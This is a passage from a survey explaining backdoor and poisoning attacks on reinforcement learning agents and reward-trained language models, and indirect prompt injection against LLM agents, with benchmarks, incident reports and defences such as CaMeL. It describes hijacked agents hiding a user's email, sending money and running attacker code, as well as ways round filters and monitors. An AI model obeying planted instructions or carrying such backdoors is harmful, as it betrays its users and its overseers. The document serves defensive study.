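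Lu and colleagues trained the attacker by repeatedly simulating the victim's whole training and keeping changes to $f$ that worsened learning. For the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, this meant training more than eight million victims. The resulting messages greatly reduced the rewards that new victims earned during training. In the pole task, what the network learned from the early part of an episode interfered with what it learned from the end. An attacker trained to improve learning instead found messages that sped it up.

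Other messages prepared the victim for later control. A simulated robot arm learned to reach for a blue circle, and after training the attacker could use messages to send it to any chosen point. The arm did this nearly as well as an agent trained directly for the attacker's goal. When the messages during training had been random, even an attacker who could practise on the finished victim did less well. All the tasks were small, and an attacker would need a good simulation of the victim's training to repeat this on a real system. As a first defence, Lu and colleagues suggest removing inputs that outsiders could control and the task doesn't need.

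This attack corrupts observations during training, so it is neither reward poisoning nor environment poisoning. The closest counterpart for classifiers is an attack that can add irrelevant marks to training images but cannot change their labels, a restriction NIST calls "label limit". The weakness also comes from the neural network, since a learner that uses a table instead is immune. The bandit attack, by contrast, succeeds against a learner that stores only an average and a count for each option.

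## Backdoors in policies and in language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reward poisoning changes how an agent behaves all the time, so an owner who watches the agent may notice. A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour intact and gives the attacker a switch. Write $\delta(s)$ for state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ for the action the attacker wants, $\pi^+$ for the backdoored policy and $\pi$ for an honestly trained one. For every ordinary state $s$, the attacker wants

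$$\pi^+(a^+ \mid \delta(s)) \approx 1 \quad \text{and} \quad V^{\pi^+}(s) \approx V^{\pi}(s)$$

The second condition serves the same purpose as the accuracy test that a dishonest trainer must pass in Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's work on street signs.

In an image classifier, a backdoor trigger such as a Post-it note changes one label. In a policy, a trigger can start a course of action that continues after the trigger has gone, and the trigger can itself be a sequence of events, such as several moves by an opponent. Planting a backdoor in a policy is also harder. Mislabelled examples are enough for a classifier, but an agent drops behaviour that lowers its return, so the attacker has to ensure that the unwanted action is rewarded during training.

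### Backdoors in Atari agents

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) gave one of the first demonstrations, using agents trained on six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Qbert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of the screen. At regular intervals during training, the attacker added the patch and set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 if it did not. A stronger attacker, such as a company paid to do the training, could also overwrite the agent's actions. The targeted attacks altered as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%.

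The agents chose the target action 99% to 100% of the time with the patch on screen and played as well as normal agents without it. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, a backdoored agent lost a life after 24 steps on average with the patch in view and after 660 steps without it. A normal agent lasted more than 600 steps either way. The attacker who could not change the agent's actions was almost as effective, with the agent losing a life after 26 steps. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) later found in *BehaviorGuard* that the trigger cut the average score of agents with this kind of backdoor from 445 to 33 in Breakout and from 16.9 to 2.1 in Pong.

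As in Pong, a single forced move usually does the agent no harm, so the attacker has to keep the patch in view until the ball returns to the paddle, which takes about 20 steps.

### Rewards that follow the victim's progress

Fixed rewards work in Breakout partly because single moves matter so little there. They can fail when the target action has serious consequences. Suppose the attacker wants the car to drive straight through whenever a yellow sticker is on the stop sign. On the approach, the attacker replaces the reward with $+c$ for driving on and $-c$ for braking. Driving on ends the episode, so it is worth $c$. Braking leads to the line, where the car can still earn 10 one step later, so it is worth $-c + 0.9 \times 10 = 9 - c$. With $c = 1$, braking wins by 8 to 1 and the car learns to ignore the sticker. In general, the target action wins only if

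$$2c > \gamma\,[V(s_a) - V(s_+)]$$

where $s_+$ is the state that the target action leads to and $s_a$ is the state that the best alternative leads to. The car needs $c$ above 4.5.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves with two small example tasks that a larger $c$ is not a general solution. In one, the future rewards of another action outweigh the bonus. In the other, the bonus for obeying the trigger makes a slow route better than a fast one, so the agent performs badly even when nobody is using the backdoor.

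Their attack, also called SleeperNets, adjusts the reward to what the agent can currently achieve. In a triggered state, it sets

$$r' = \mathbf{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the return that the agent's present policy can expect from the next state. This subtracts exactly what the agent will earn later, so the target action is worth 1 in total and every other action is worth 0. If the car brakes at a stickered sign, it receives −9 now and 9 later. The attack also corrects the reward one step earlier, so that meeting the trigger neither helps nor hurts the agent.

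The attacker cannot read $V$ directly, and it changes as the agent learns. In SleeperNets, the attacker therefore waits until an episode ends, adds up the rewards that followed each step, and edits the stored record before the agent learns from it. This requires access to the machine where the agent trains.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal in the altered task only if it always takes the target action when the trigger appears. They also prove that its behaviour in ordinary states is optimal in the altered task exactly when it is optimal in the original task. A learning algorithm that finds the best policy for the altered task therefore also learns the backdoor. Real algorithms only approximate the best policy, but in six tasks, including simulated driving and Bitcoin trading, agents poisoned by their attack, SleeperNets, took the target action 100% of the time when the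 trigger appeared. Their ordinary returns were at least 96.5% of a normal agent's. The TrojDRL attack, when limited to altering states and rewards, had success rates of 57.2% in a highway-merging task and 99.8% in Breakout. SleeperNets stopped poisoning whenever its success rate reached 100%, so it altered only 0.0006% of steps in the trading task.

### Keeping the rewards normal

The SleeperNets backdoor attack can require rewards far larger than any the task produces. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and another backdoor attack, TrojDRL, produced rewards from about −5 to +6 (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A simple range check would detect these rewards, and many training programs clip extreme rewards anyway.

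Their newer attack, Q-Incept, stays within the normal range by also falsifying the record of what the agent did. Suppose the car brakes, waits and crosses safely. The attacker edits the stored record of the approach to show a sticker on the sign and "drive on" in place of "brake". The car then learns that driving past a stickered sign leads to the safe outcome that braking actually produced. A separate network estimates which steps went well enough to be worth relabelling.

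The table shows how often agents took the target action when all three attacks had to keep rewards within the normal range.

| Task | Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
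| Network defence | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway merging | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Editing the action after the fact is much like mislabelling a training image, except that the attacker must also know which steps led to high returns.

### A malicious simulator

All these attackers can change rewards. Many robotics simulators only receive actions and return states, while the user's own program computes the reward. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest developer of such a simulator can plant a backdoor without seeing or changing any reward.

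The Daze attack occasionally shows the agent a triggered state. If the agent takes the target action, the action has no effect and the simulator returns the same state without the trigger, so the agent isn't penalised. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. Acting at random is bad in almost every task, so taking the target action becomes the best choice. The proof assumes that random behaviour is never optimal in the original task.

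In three simulated control tasks with triggers in 1% of states, agents came within a small margin of the target action 92% to 98% of the time, and their ordinary returns stayed close to normal. TrojDRL reached 20% to 66% and SleeperNets at most 7.5%. However, the researchers had to adapt these two attacks from tasks with a short list of actions, and a better adaptation might raise those rates.

The researchers also moved the trained policies onto physical robots. When the trigger was present, a wheeled robot accelerated into another robot at a crossing, and a serving robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying. These runs show that the backdoor can survive the move from simulation to hardware, but they don't show how often it does. *When the World Lies* (2026) extends backdoors to world models, which are networks that learn to predict an environment and whose predictions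 a controller can rely on.

### Triggers made of an opponent's moves

An agent with memory can keep misbehaving after the trigger disappears. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with a recurrent network. The agent's behaviour changed completely when the trigger appeared and did not change back when the trigger was gone.

Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, combined this with a trigger that needs no access to the victim's observations. In their two-player robot contests, the opponent sets off the backdoor by standing still for a short time, and the victim then tries to lose as fast as possible. They trained one policy to win and another to lose quickly. They then recorded games in which the victim switched from the first policy to the second after the trigger, and trained a recurrent network to copy the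 recordings.

| Contest | Victim's win rate without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Run to Goal (humanoid) | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% |

In the humanoid version of Run to Goal, the trigger made the victim both win and lose less often, because 69% of the contests became ties.

The BACKDOORL attacker does all of the victim's training, whereas the attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) only plays against the victim. Developers often download opponents for their agents to practise against. The malicious opponent plays normally most of the time but occasionally makes the trigger moves, which in the main tests meant doing nothing for four steps. If the victim responds with the four moves the attacker has chosen, the opponent starts losing on purpose. This raises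 the victim's score, so the victim learns to give that response.

At a trigger rate of 3%, the victims responded to between 31% and 91% of triggers, depending on the game and the network. Recurrent networks were more vulnerable than networks that saw only the last ten frames, presumably because they can better connect a response with a reward that comes later. In Boxing, one victim's average score fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when an opponent spent 30% of its steps on trigger moves. The attack sometimes had visible effects even against a normal opponent. One Pong victim scored 15.3 in that setting, compared with 18.9 for a victim trained without the attack. A careful user might also notice the extra code that the malicious opponent needs to keep score and switch between behaviours.

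This attack is the training-time counterpart of an adversarial policy. Every move is legal, and the victim receives exactly the rewards defined by the game's rules.

### Defences for policies

Kiourti and colleagues tried defences built for classifiers. One looks for two clusters in a network's internal activity, on the assumption that a backdoored network picks the target label for different reasons on clean and triggered inputs. It failed because a normal agent may already choose the same action for several reasons, and because so few training states were poisoned. Another searches for a small patch that forces a given output. It found something close to the real trigger when the backdoor targeted a single action, but not when the backdoor made the agent act at random. A third retrains the network after removing suspicious examples, but an agent has no correct labels to retrain on.

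Retraining on normal play gives only partial protection against backdoors. In the BACKDOORL contests, it raised the backdoored agent's win rate under the trigger by 7 to 15 percentage points in three cases and lowered it in the fourth. In the game Surround, 128,000 extra training steps against normal players cut the success rate of Liu and colleagues' trigger from 83.2% to 69.5%.

A defence designed for agents filters each observation to remove patterns that clean observations do not contain. Against Q-Incept with an ordinary trigger, it cut the attack's success rate to 18% while the agent still played well. The attacker then ran the same filter, saw what was left of the trigger, and trained the agent to respond to that. After that, no setting of the filter stopped the attack without also ruining the agent's play.

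Yu and colleagues watch the agent's actions instead of looking for the trigger. Their defence, BehaviorGuard, computes at each step

$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \Big(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)^2$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability the policy gives to action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are that probability's mean and standard deviation in clean runs. An action that usually has probability 0.3, give or take 0.1, adds 18 to the score if it jumps to 0.9. After five suspicious steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's action half the time with the one that is most common at that point in a clean run.

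In Breakout, the defence raised the score under attack from 33 to 518; the undefended agent scored 445 with no trigger. It also worked against attacks that kept rewards normal, where two earlier defences recovered only 64% and 72% of the lost performance. But it needs a reliable record of clean behaviour, and Yu and colleagues have not tested it against an attacker who trains the backdoor to keep this score low. Replacing actions according to the time step suits games that unfold in much the same way each time, but it would be risky for a car in traffic, where the right action depends on what other drivers are doing.

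### Language models trained on human preferences

Developers use reinforcement learning to shape how a language model answers. The model's state is the text so far, and its action is the next piece of text. In training on human preferences, people compare two answers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$. A second network, the reward model, learns a score $r$ that predicts their choices, usually through

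$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

The language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who supplies some of the comparisons can influence the reward model and, through it, the language model. The attacks in this section all take place during training, whereas hijacking works on a finished agent through text it reads.

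In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr tampered with human feedback so that a trigger word such as "SUDO" would make the trained model produce harmful answers. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes RankPoison, a 2024 attack that poisons preference data so that a trigger makes the model's answers much longer.

Such attacks have two stages. First, the attacker corrupts the reward model with false comparisons. This is ordinary data poisoning, because the reward model learns from labelled comparisons just as a classifier learns from labelled images. Second, the language model has to pick up the backdoor from the reward model's scores, since it isn't trained on the false comparisons. This can happen only if, during training, it responds to prompts containing the trigger with answers that the corrupted reward model scores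 highly, so poisoning the reward model doesn't guarantee a backdoor in the language model.

### Language models trained on automatically checked rewards

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common method samples several answers to each prompt and gives answer $i$ the weight

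$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is the checker's score. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and correct answers score 1, each correct answer has a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

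This setting has no reward model to corrupt, and Guo and colleagues also left the checker untouched. Their attacker adds prompts that combine a trigger, a task the checker can verify and a harmful request, designed so that a model that refuses the request also fails the task. A refusal therefore earns no reward, while an answer that complies and solves the task does.

They added 200 such prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 examples in mathematics, science or programming. They tested five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all released before 2025. With the trigger present, the backdoored models gave harmful answers in 60% to 76% of cases, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, the poisoned prompts lowered the models' safety scores by at most 0.6 points and their task accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

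Training on the 200 poisoned prompts alone produced almost the same success rates as mixing them with thousands of clean ones. The clean examples did not dilute the backdoor, probably because they rarely contain the trigger, the same reason as in Souly, Rando and colleagues' experiments.

The poisoned prompts contain no harmful answers for the models to copy, so the models produced their own. Guo and colleagues found that safety training had made harmful answers rare, but some still appeared with enough sampling. Reinforcement learning then made whichever answers the checker rewarded more common. If a model never gave a harmful answer during training, this attack would have none to reinforce.

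The checker also made no mistakes, because the mathematical answers it approved were correct. Its designers had assumed that rewarding correct answers was enough, and the attacker exploited that assumption, as in the fake ratings attack.

### What depends on learning from reward

One way to separate ordinary data poisoning from attacks that need reward-driven learning is to check whether the attack still works on a learner that copies recorded examples. BACKDOORL does, because its victim already learns this way. The first stage of an attack on human preferences also works on such a learner. Q-Incept partly works, because its false records pair a triggered state with the target action, and a learner that copied them would learn the same response.

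The losing opponent, the malicious simulator and the poisoned RLVR prompts would not work in this way, because none of them supplies a worked example of the bad behaviour. The victim has to try that behaviour and find that it is rewarded.

The condition $2c > \gamma\,[V(s_a) - V(s_+)]$ isolates a different factor, time. If an episode lasts one step, there are no later rewards, so the right-hand side is zero and any positive $c$ is enough. Rewarding the target action is then hardly different from supplying a false label, and SleeperNets' adjustments for later rewards are unnecessary.

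Language model training shows that one of the two factors can be present without the other. The checker scores a whole answer at once, so one can treat the answer as a single action with no later states. The RLVR attack still depends on reward, because the model has to produce the harmful answer before training can reinforce it. A defender who searches for wrong labels or false rewards can expose TrojDRL but would find nothing in the RLVR training set, where every reward is correct. The harm there comes from what the prompts require the model to do to earn the reward.

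## Hijacking language model agents

A language model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model and uses tools to carry out the actions the model selects. The tools might let it read email, search the web, edit files or make payments. Much of the text the agent reads comes from strangers. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in that text to make the agent pursue the attacker's task. Unlike a backdoor attack, hijacking requires no access to the model's training.

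*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker leaves text where somebody else's system will retrieve it, such as in a web page, a code repository or an email. People were already using prompt injection to talk chatbots out of their restrictions, but researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper demonstrated the indirect attack on Bing's chatbot, code completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. Text on a web page worked even when human visitors couldn't see it. The attack takes little technical skill, because the attacker writes ordinary language and may only need to state a goal, leaving the model to work out the steps.

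### From an email to a missed deadline

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition to hijack agents. One of its scenarios runs as follows:

1. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email.
2. The model calls the email tool, which returns the inbox. It includes a message about a contract deadline and a fake marketing email from the attacker.
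3. The fake email contains instructions to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary.
4. The model adopts these steps as part of its plan and calls the tool that marks messages as read.
5. The user receives a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

The agent had permission to make both tool calls. To see why the planted text can have this effect, write $u$ for the user's request, $a_i$ for the agent's actions and $o_i$ for what the tools return. The model chooses each action from the whole transcript so far:

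$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_t, o_t)$$

The attacker controls part of one tool result, $o_k$. Developers train models to follow $u$ and to treat tool results as information, but nothing in the program enforces this learned tendency. The attacker's text also stays in the transcript, so it can influence every later action.

### What separates hijacking from evasion

An evasion attacker usually has to keep the change to the input small so that a person sees nothing wrong, but a hijacker can fill the available space with any text. The hijacker still has reason to hide the attack, and can often do so by keeping signs of it out of the agent's final answer, since few users read the log of tool calls. For most attacks, Dziemian and colleagues therefore counted an attempt as successful only if the answer gave no sign of the attack.

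The attack also doesn't require the model to misread anything. False lane markings fool a car's perception, so they usually stop working once the car has an accurate map. A perfect transcription of the inbox wouldn't help the email assistant, because it had already read the fake email correctly and went wrong by treating the text as an instruction.

Some cases fall in between. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a hotel listing whose planted text makes an agent always recommend that hotel. The agent still does its task but gets one answer wrong, much like a classifier under an evasion attack. If the listing achieved the same result with false claims about the hotel's rooms, it would be ordinary deception.

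Instructions can also reach a machine through a camera. Greshake and colleagues built an example in which an image carried the prompt, and a robot or car that plans with a vision-language model may be able to read any sign in view. Unlike the stickers on Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign, which made a classifier misread it, a placard directing vehicles into a side street would work only if the car read it correctly. The car could not protect itself by ignoring all written instructions from strangers, because it has to obey some, such as signs at roadworks. It would have to judge whether whoever put up the sign had the authority to do so, which the camera image may not show.

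### AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues built AgentDojo, a set of simulated applications for testing agents under attack. The first version has 97 user tasks in four settings (office work, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and banking). Combining these with the attackers' goals for each setting gives 629 security tests. In one test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account.

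AgentDojo reports three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security tests in which it completes the user's task without any of the attacker's side effects.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share in which it achieves the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code computes all three, mostly by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards. A language model judge would be risky, because planted text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

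An agent that does nothing is perfectly secure, so usefulness must be measured separately. In later tests reported in *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), one defence blocked every attack on four small models, but those models completed fewer than 10% of their tasks under attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack, possibly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried it.

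Small details of the planted text made a large difference to the success rate. Against GPT-4o, an attack succeeded in 47.7% of tests when it addressed both the model and its user by the right names, but in only 23.2% when it got the user's name wrong.

### The US government's tests of January 2025

Testing with a fixed set of attacks can make a new model look safer than it is. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That version resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack worked in 11% of tests in the office setting. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against this model and tried them on the rest, where the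 best one worked in 81% of tests. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, although they weren't designed for them.

CAISI added more dangerous goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address, copying all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried them out.

The number of attempts matters as well. On five selected goals, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 25 attempts raised the average to 80%. If every attempt at every goal had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost never all fail:

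$$1 - (1 - 0.57)^{25} > 0.999999$$

The observed 80% is well below that, so some goals must have been much harder to achieve than others. The 57% is also an average that gives every goal equal weight, so sending a harmless email counts as much as running a malicious program. Counting wrong actions in Pong without considering which of them lose the point has the same weakness.

### Competitions and system cards in 2026

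Dziemian and colleagues describe a much larger competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Some attempts succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of those on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of those on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

These rates don't estimate how often attacks work in everyday use. The participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, which real attackers seldom do. But they could plant only one text per conversation and couldn't adapt it to the agent's replies. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

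Attacks also carried over between models. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had succeeded against the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One template framed the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel and, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

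Developers now publish results on a benchmark from the same organiser, the security company Gray Swan. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. These figures were published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and reported by Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
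|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The rate with a single attempt was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on this benchmark, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

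Results for the same model vary widely with the agent's task. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reported. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Browser agents running on Opus 5 withstood attacks in all 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. That is a strong result, but it may not hold against new attacks designed for the model, since such attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81% in CAISI's tests.

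### Attacks that wait and attacks that spread

An agent with long-term memory carries text from one session to the next. Greshake and colleagues noted that a planted instruction could get the model to copy it into that memory. The agent would then read the instruction again in later sessions, even after the original web page was gone. The patch in Wu and colleagues' robot experiments also did harm after its removal, because the robot had already moved off course, whereas a memory attack leaves the instruction itself in place.

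An attack can also get past a defence by waiting. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a filter that makes the agent choose its tools for each task before it reads any untrusted data, so an agent asked only to summarise email has no tool for sending it. The filter cut attack success to 7.5%, but the researchers described an untested way around it. If the user keeps giving tasks in the same session, planted text could tell the agent to wait for a task that needs the tool the attack requires.

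An agent that both reads and sends messages could pass the text on to other agents, as a computer worm does. Suppose a hijacked agent writes to $n$ other agents, each of which falls for the message with probability $p$. It then hijacks

$$R = np$$

others on average, and the attack can keep growing only if $R$ is above 1. With 40 contacts, $p$ has to exceed 2.5%. The 0.5% success rate for Opus 4.5 looks safely below that, but it includes all the failed experiments of people searching for an attack. A worm would copy a text that had already worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had come from, at least half succeeded again. At $p = 0.5$, each hijacked agent would hijack 20 more. Those reruns used the same conversation each time, so a worm that has to work in many different mailboxes would do worse, though it could do a great deal worse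 and still spread.

Both attacks depend on the agent acting more than once and writing something that it, or another agent, reads later. They cannot work against a classifier that labels each input and stores nothing.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can take actions across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. MITRE (2026), a US research organisation that maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS, examined four security problems that researchers had reported in OpenClaw within ten days:

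- On January 25, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. Through them, the researcher could read passwords for connected services and give the agent orders in its chat window.
- On January 26, researchers showed that a "skill", an add-on that users download, could contain a hidden prompt that led to arbitrary code running on the user's machine. They also exploited flaws in the download site to make the skill look trustworthy, and it had more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
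- On February 1, a researcher reported that one click on a malicious link let an attacker change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for user confirmation and run commands on the computer.
- On February 3, the security company HiddenLayer showed that text on a web page could make the agent run a script. The script added lasting instructions to the agent's future prompts, through which the attacker could keep sending new commands.

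MITRE also found that OpenClaw stored everything in its memory in the same way, including text from websites, commands from the user and output from add-ons. No entry had a label showing how far to trust it, and none expired.

MITRE concluded that such systems create entirely new paths of attack that traditional security models don't cover, and it recorded seven new techniques. The four cases only partly support this. The exposed control panels and the malicious link are familiar security failures that would have been serious in any program with the same access. The agent made them worse because it held so many passwords and could run so many tools. Only the poisoned skill and the HiddenLayer attack rely on the model obeying text from an outsider.

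### The confused-deputy reading

Many security specialists would say that even those two attacks are nothing new. A "confused deputy" is a program that someone tricks into misusing authority they don't have themselves. In the textbook example, a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the bills. An email assistant that marks messages as read on a stranger's instructions fits this description well. CAISI takes a similar view, calling hijacking "the latest incarnation of an age-old computer security problem", namely the failure to separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

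This reading suggests a remedy that doesn't require a better model. An attacker who hijacks an agent can do less if the agent has only the permissions its current task needs. Organisations have begun to apply this principle of least privilege to agents, according to a government notice in the Federal Register (2026).

This view also explains why the same planted text is harmless in some systems. A model that can only label an email as spam has no authority to misuse, so the worst an attacker can get from it is a wrong label. The harm in hijacking comes from the tools the model can use. On this view, hijacking belongs with older attacks on software rather than with evasion and poisoning.

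The compiler and the language model differ in how they can be repaired. The compiler's programmers can add a check on whose permission applies to each file, and the check will work every time. Debenedetti and colleagues observe that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data, because both arrive as text. The probability that a model obeys a planted instruction depends on its training and on the wording of the attack. Programmers don't need to run 272,000 attacks on an ordinary permission check to measure how often it fails. The confused-deputy reading describes the structure of the attack correctly, but the weakness that lets the attack through is learned, as in evasion.

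### Separating instructions from data

The most thorough defences are designed for a model that may be fooled, and use ordinary code around it to keep the user's instructions separate from untrusted text. The best-known is CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks that record against a security policy.

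In the email example, CaMeL's planner would write a program that fetches the inbox, asks the second model which messages are urgent and shows the result. The program contains no call to mark anything as read, and the fake email can't add one because the planner never receives that email. But the second model does receive it, and might still leave the deadline message out of its answer.

The record of origins matters when planted text changes a value that the program needs. Suppose the program looks up a colleague's address in chat messages and then sends a document to it. An attacker could get the second model to return a different address. The tool call is the one the user wanted, but the policy can refuse it because the address came from an untrusted source.

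Xu and colleagues measured the drawbacks of this protection on a later version of AgentDojo, using 15 open-weight models, 13 of which have 12 billion parameters or fewer. Progent, also in the table, uses the agent's model to write rules about which tool calls to allow. CapLite is Xu and colleagues' defence.

| Defence | Tasks solved without attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tokens per task |
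|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped more than 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but agents using it solved fewer than half as many tasks and processed more than three times as much text. Much of the loss came from models failing to write a working program, which happened in 68% of runs with the worst model. In the Gemma-4 family, this failure rate fell from 22.9% for the smallest model to 3.3% for the largest. That suggests stronger models would lose less performance, although Xu and colleagues found no significant trend with capability across all 15 models.

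CapLite fixes the list of actions that change anything before the agent reads untrusted text, without asking the model for a program or a policy. It allows such an action only if the user's request states every recipient, amount and destination. This explains why no attack succeeded. If the user asks to pay a bill without giving the account number, CapLite has to stop and ask, but such cases make up only 8% to 12% of its failures. Most of the lost utility comes from small models planning badly, often by omitting an action the task needs. CapLite does not protect the wording of messages and answers, and Xu and colleagues excluded from the attack count the 20 tests per model in which the attacker only wanted a particular sentence in the agent's answer.

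Other teams report further drawbacks. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lightweight defences such as filters, because it has to write a program, repair any errors and call the second model repeatedly. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that the planner needs the format of each tool's output in advance, since it writes code to process output it never receives. Someone has to document each tool's format, but only once.

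CaMeL also checks each tool call as it happens, which makes rules about whole sequences hard to express. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a company's security team has an agent that must open a ticket for every incident and not finish until somebody has resolved the incident or passed it on. No single call breaks that rule. Their extension of CaMeL checks the planned program against such rules before anything runs.

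Planning everything in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before each step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with branches for whatever the screen might show. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

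Planted text could no longer add actions to these agents' plans, but attackers could still influence which branch of the plan an agent followed. In one attack, Foerster and colleagues disguised part of an advertisement as a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In another, they altered the pixels of an advertisement until the model that reads the screen returned the wrong place to click. This is an evasion attack of the kind Mądry and colleagues studied on image classifiers, and separating instructions from data does not prevent it.

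## How reinforcement learning researchers classify the attacks

The attacks described so far differ in what the attacker changes, when and why. Reinforcement learning researchers have classified them in several ways and disagree about which of these differences to sort by first, largely because their classifications serve different purposes.

### Sorting by component

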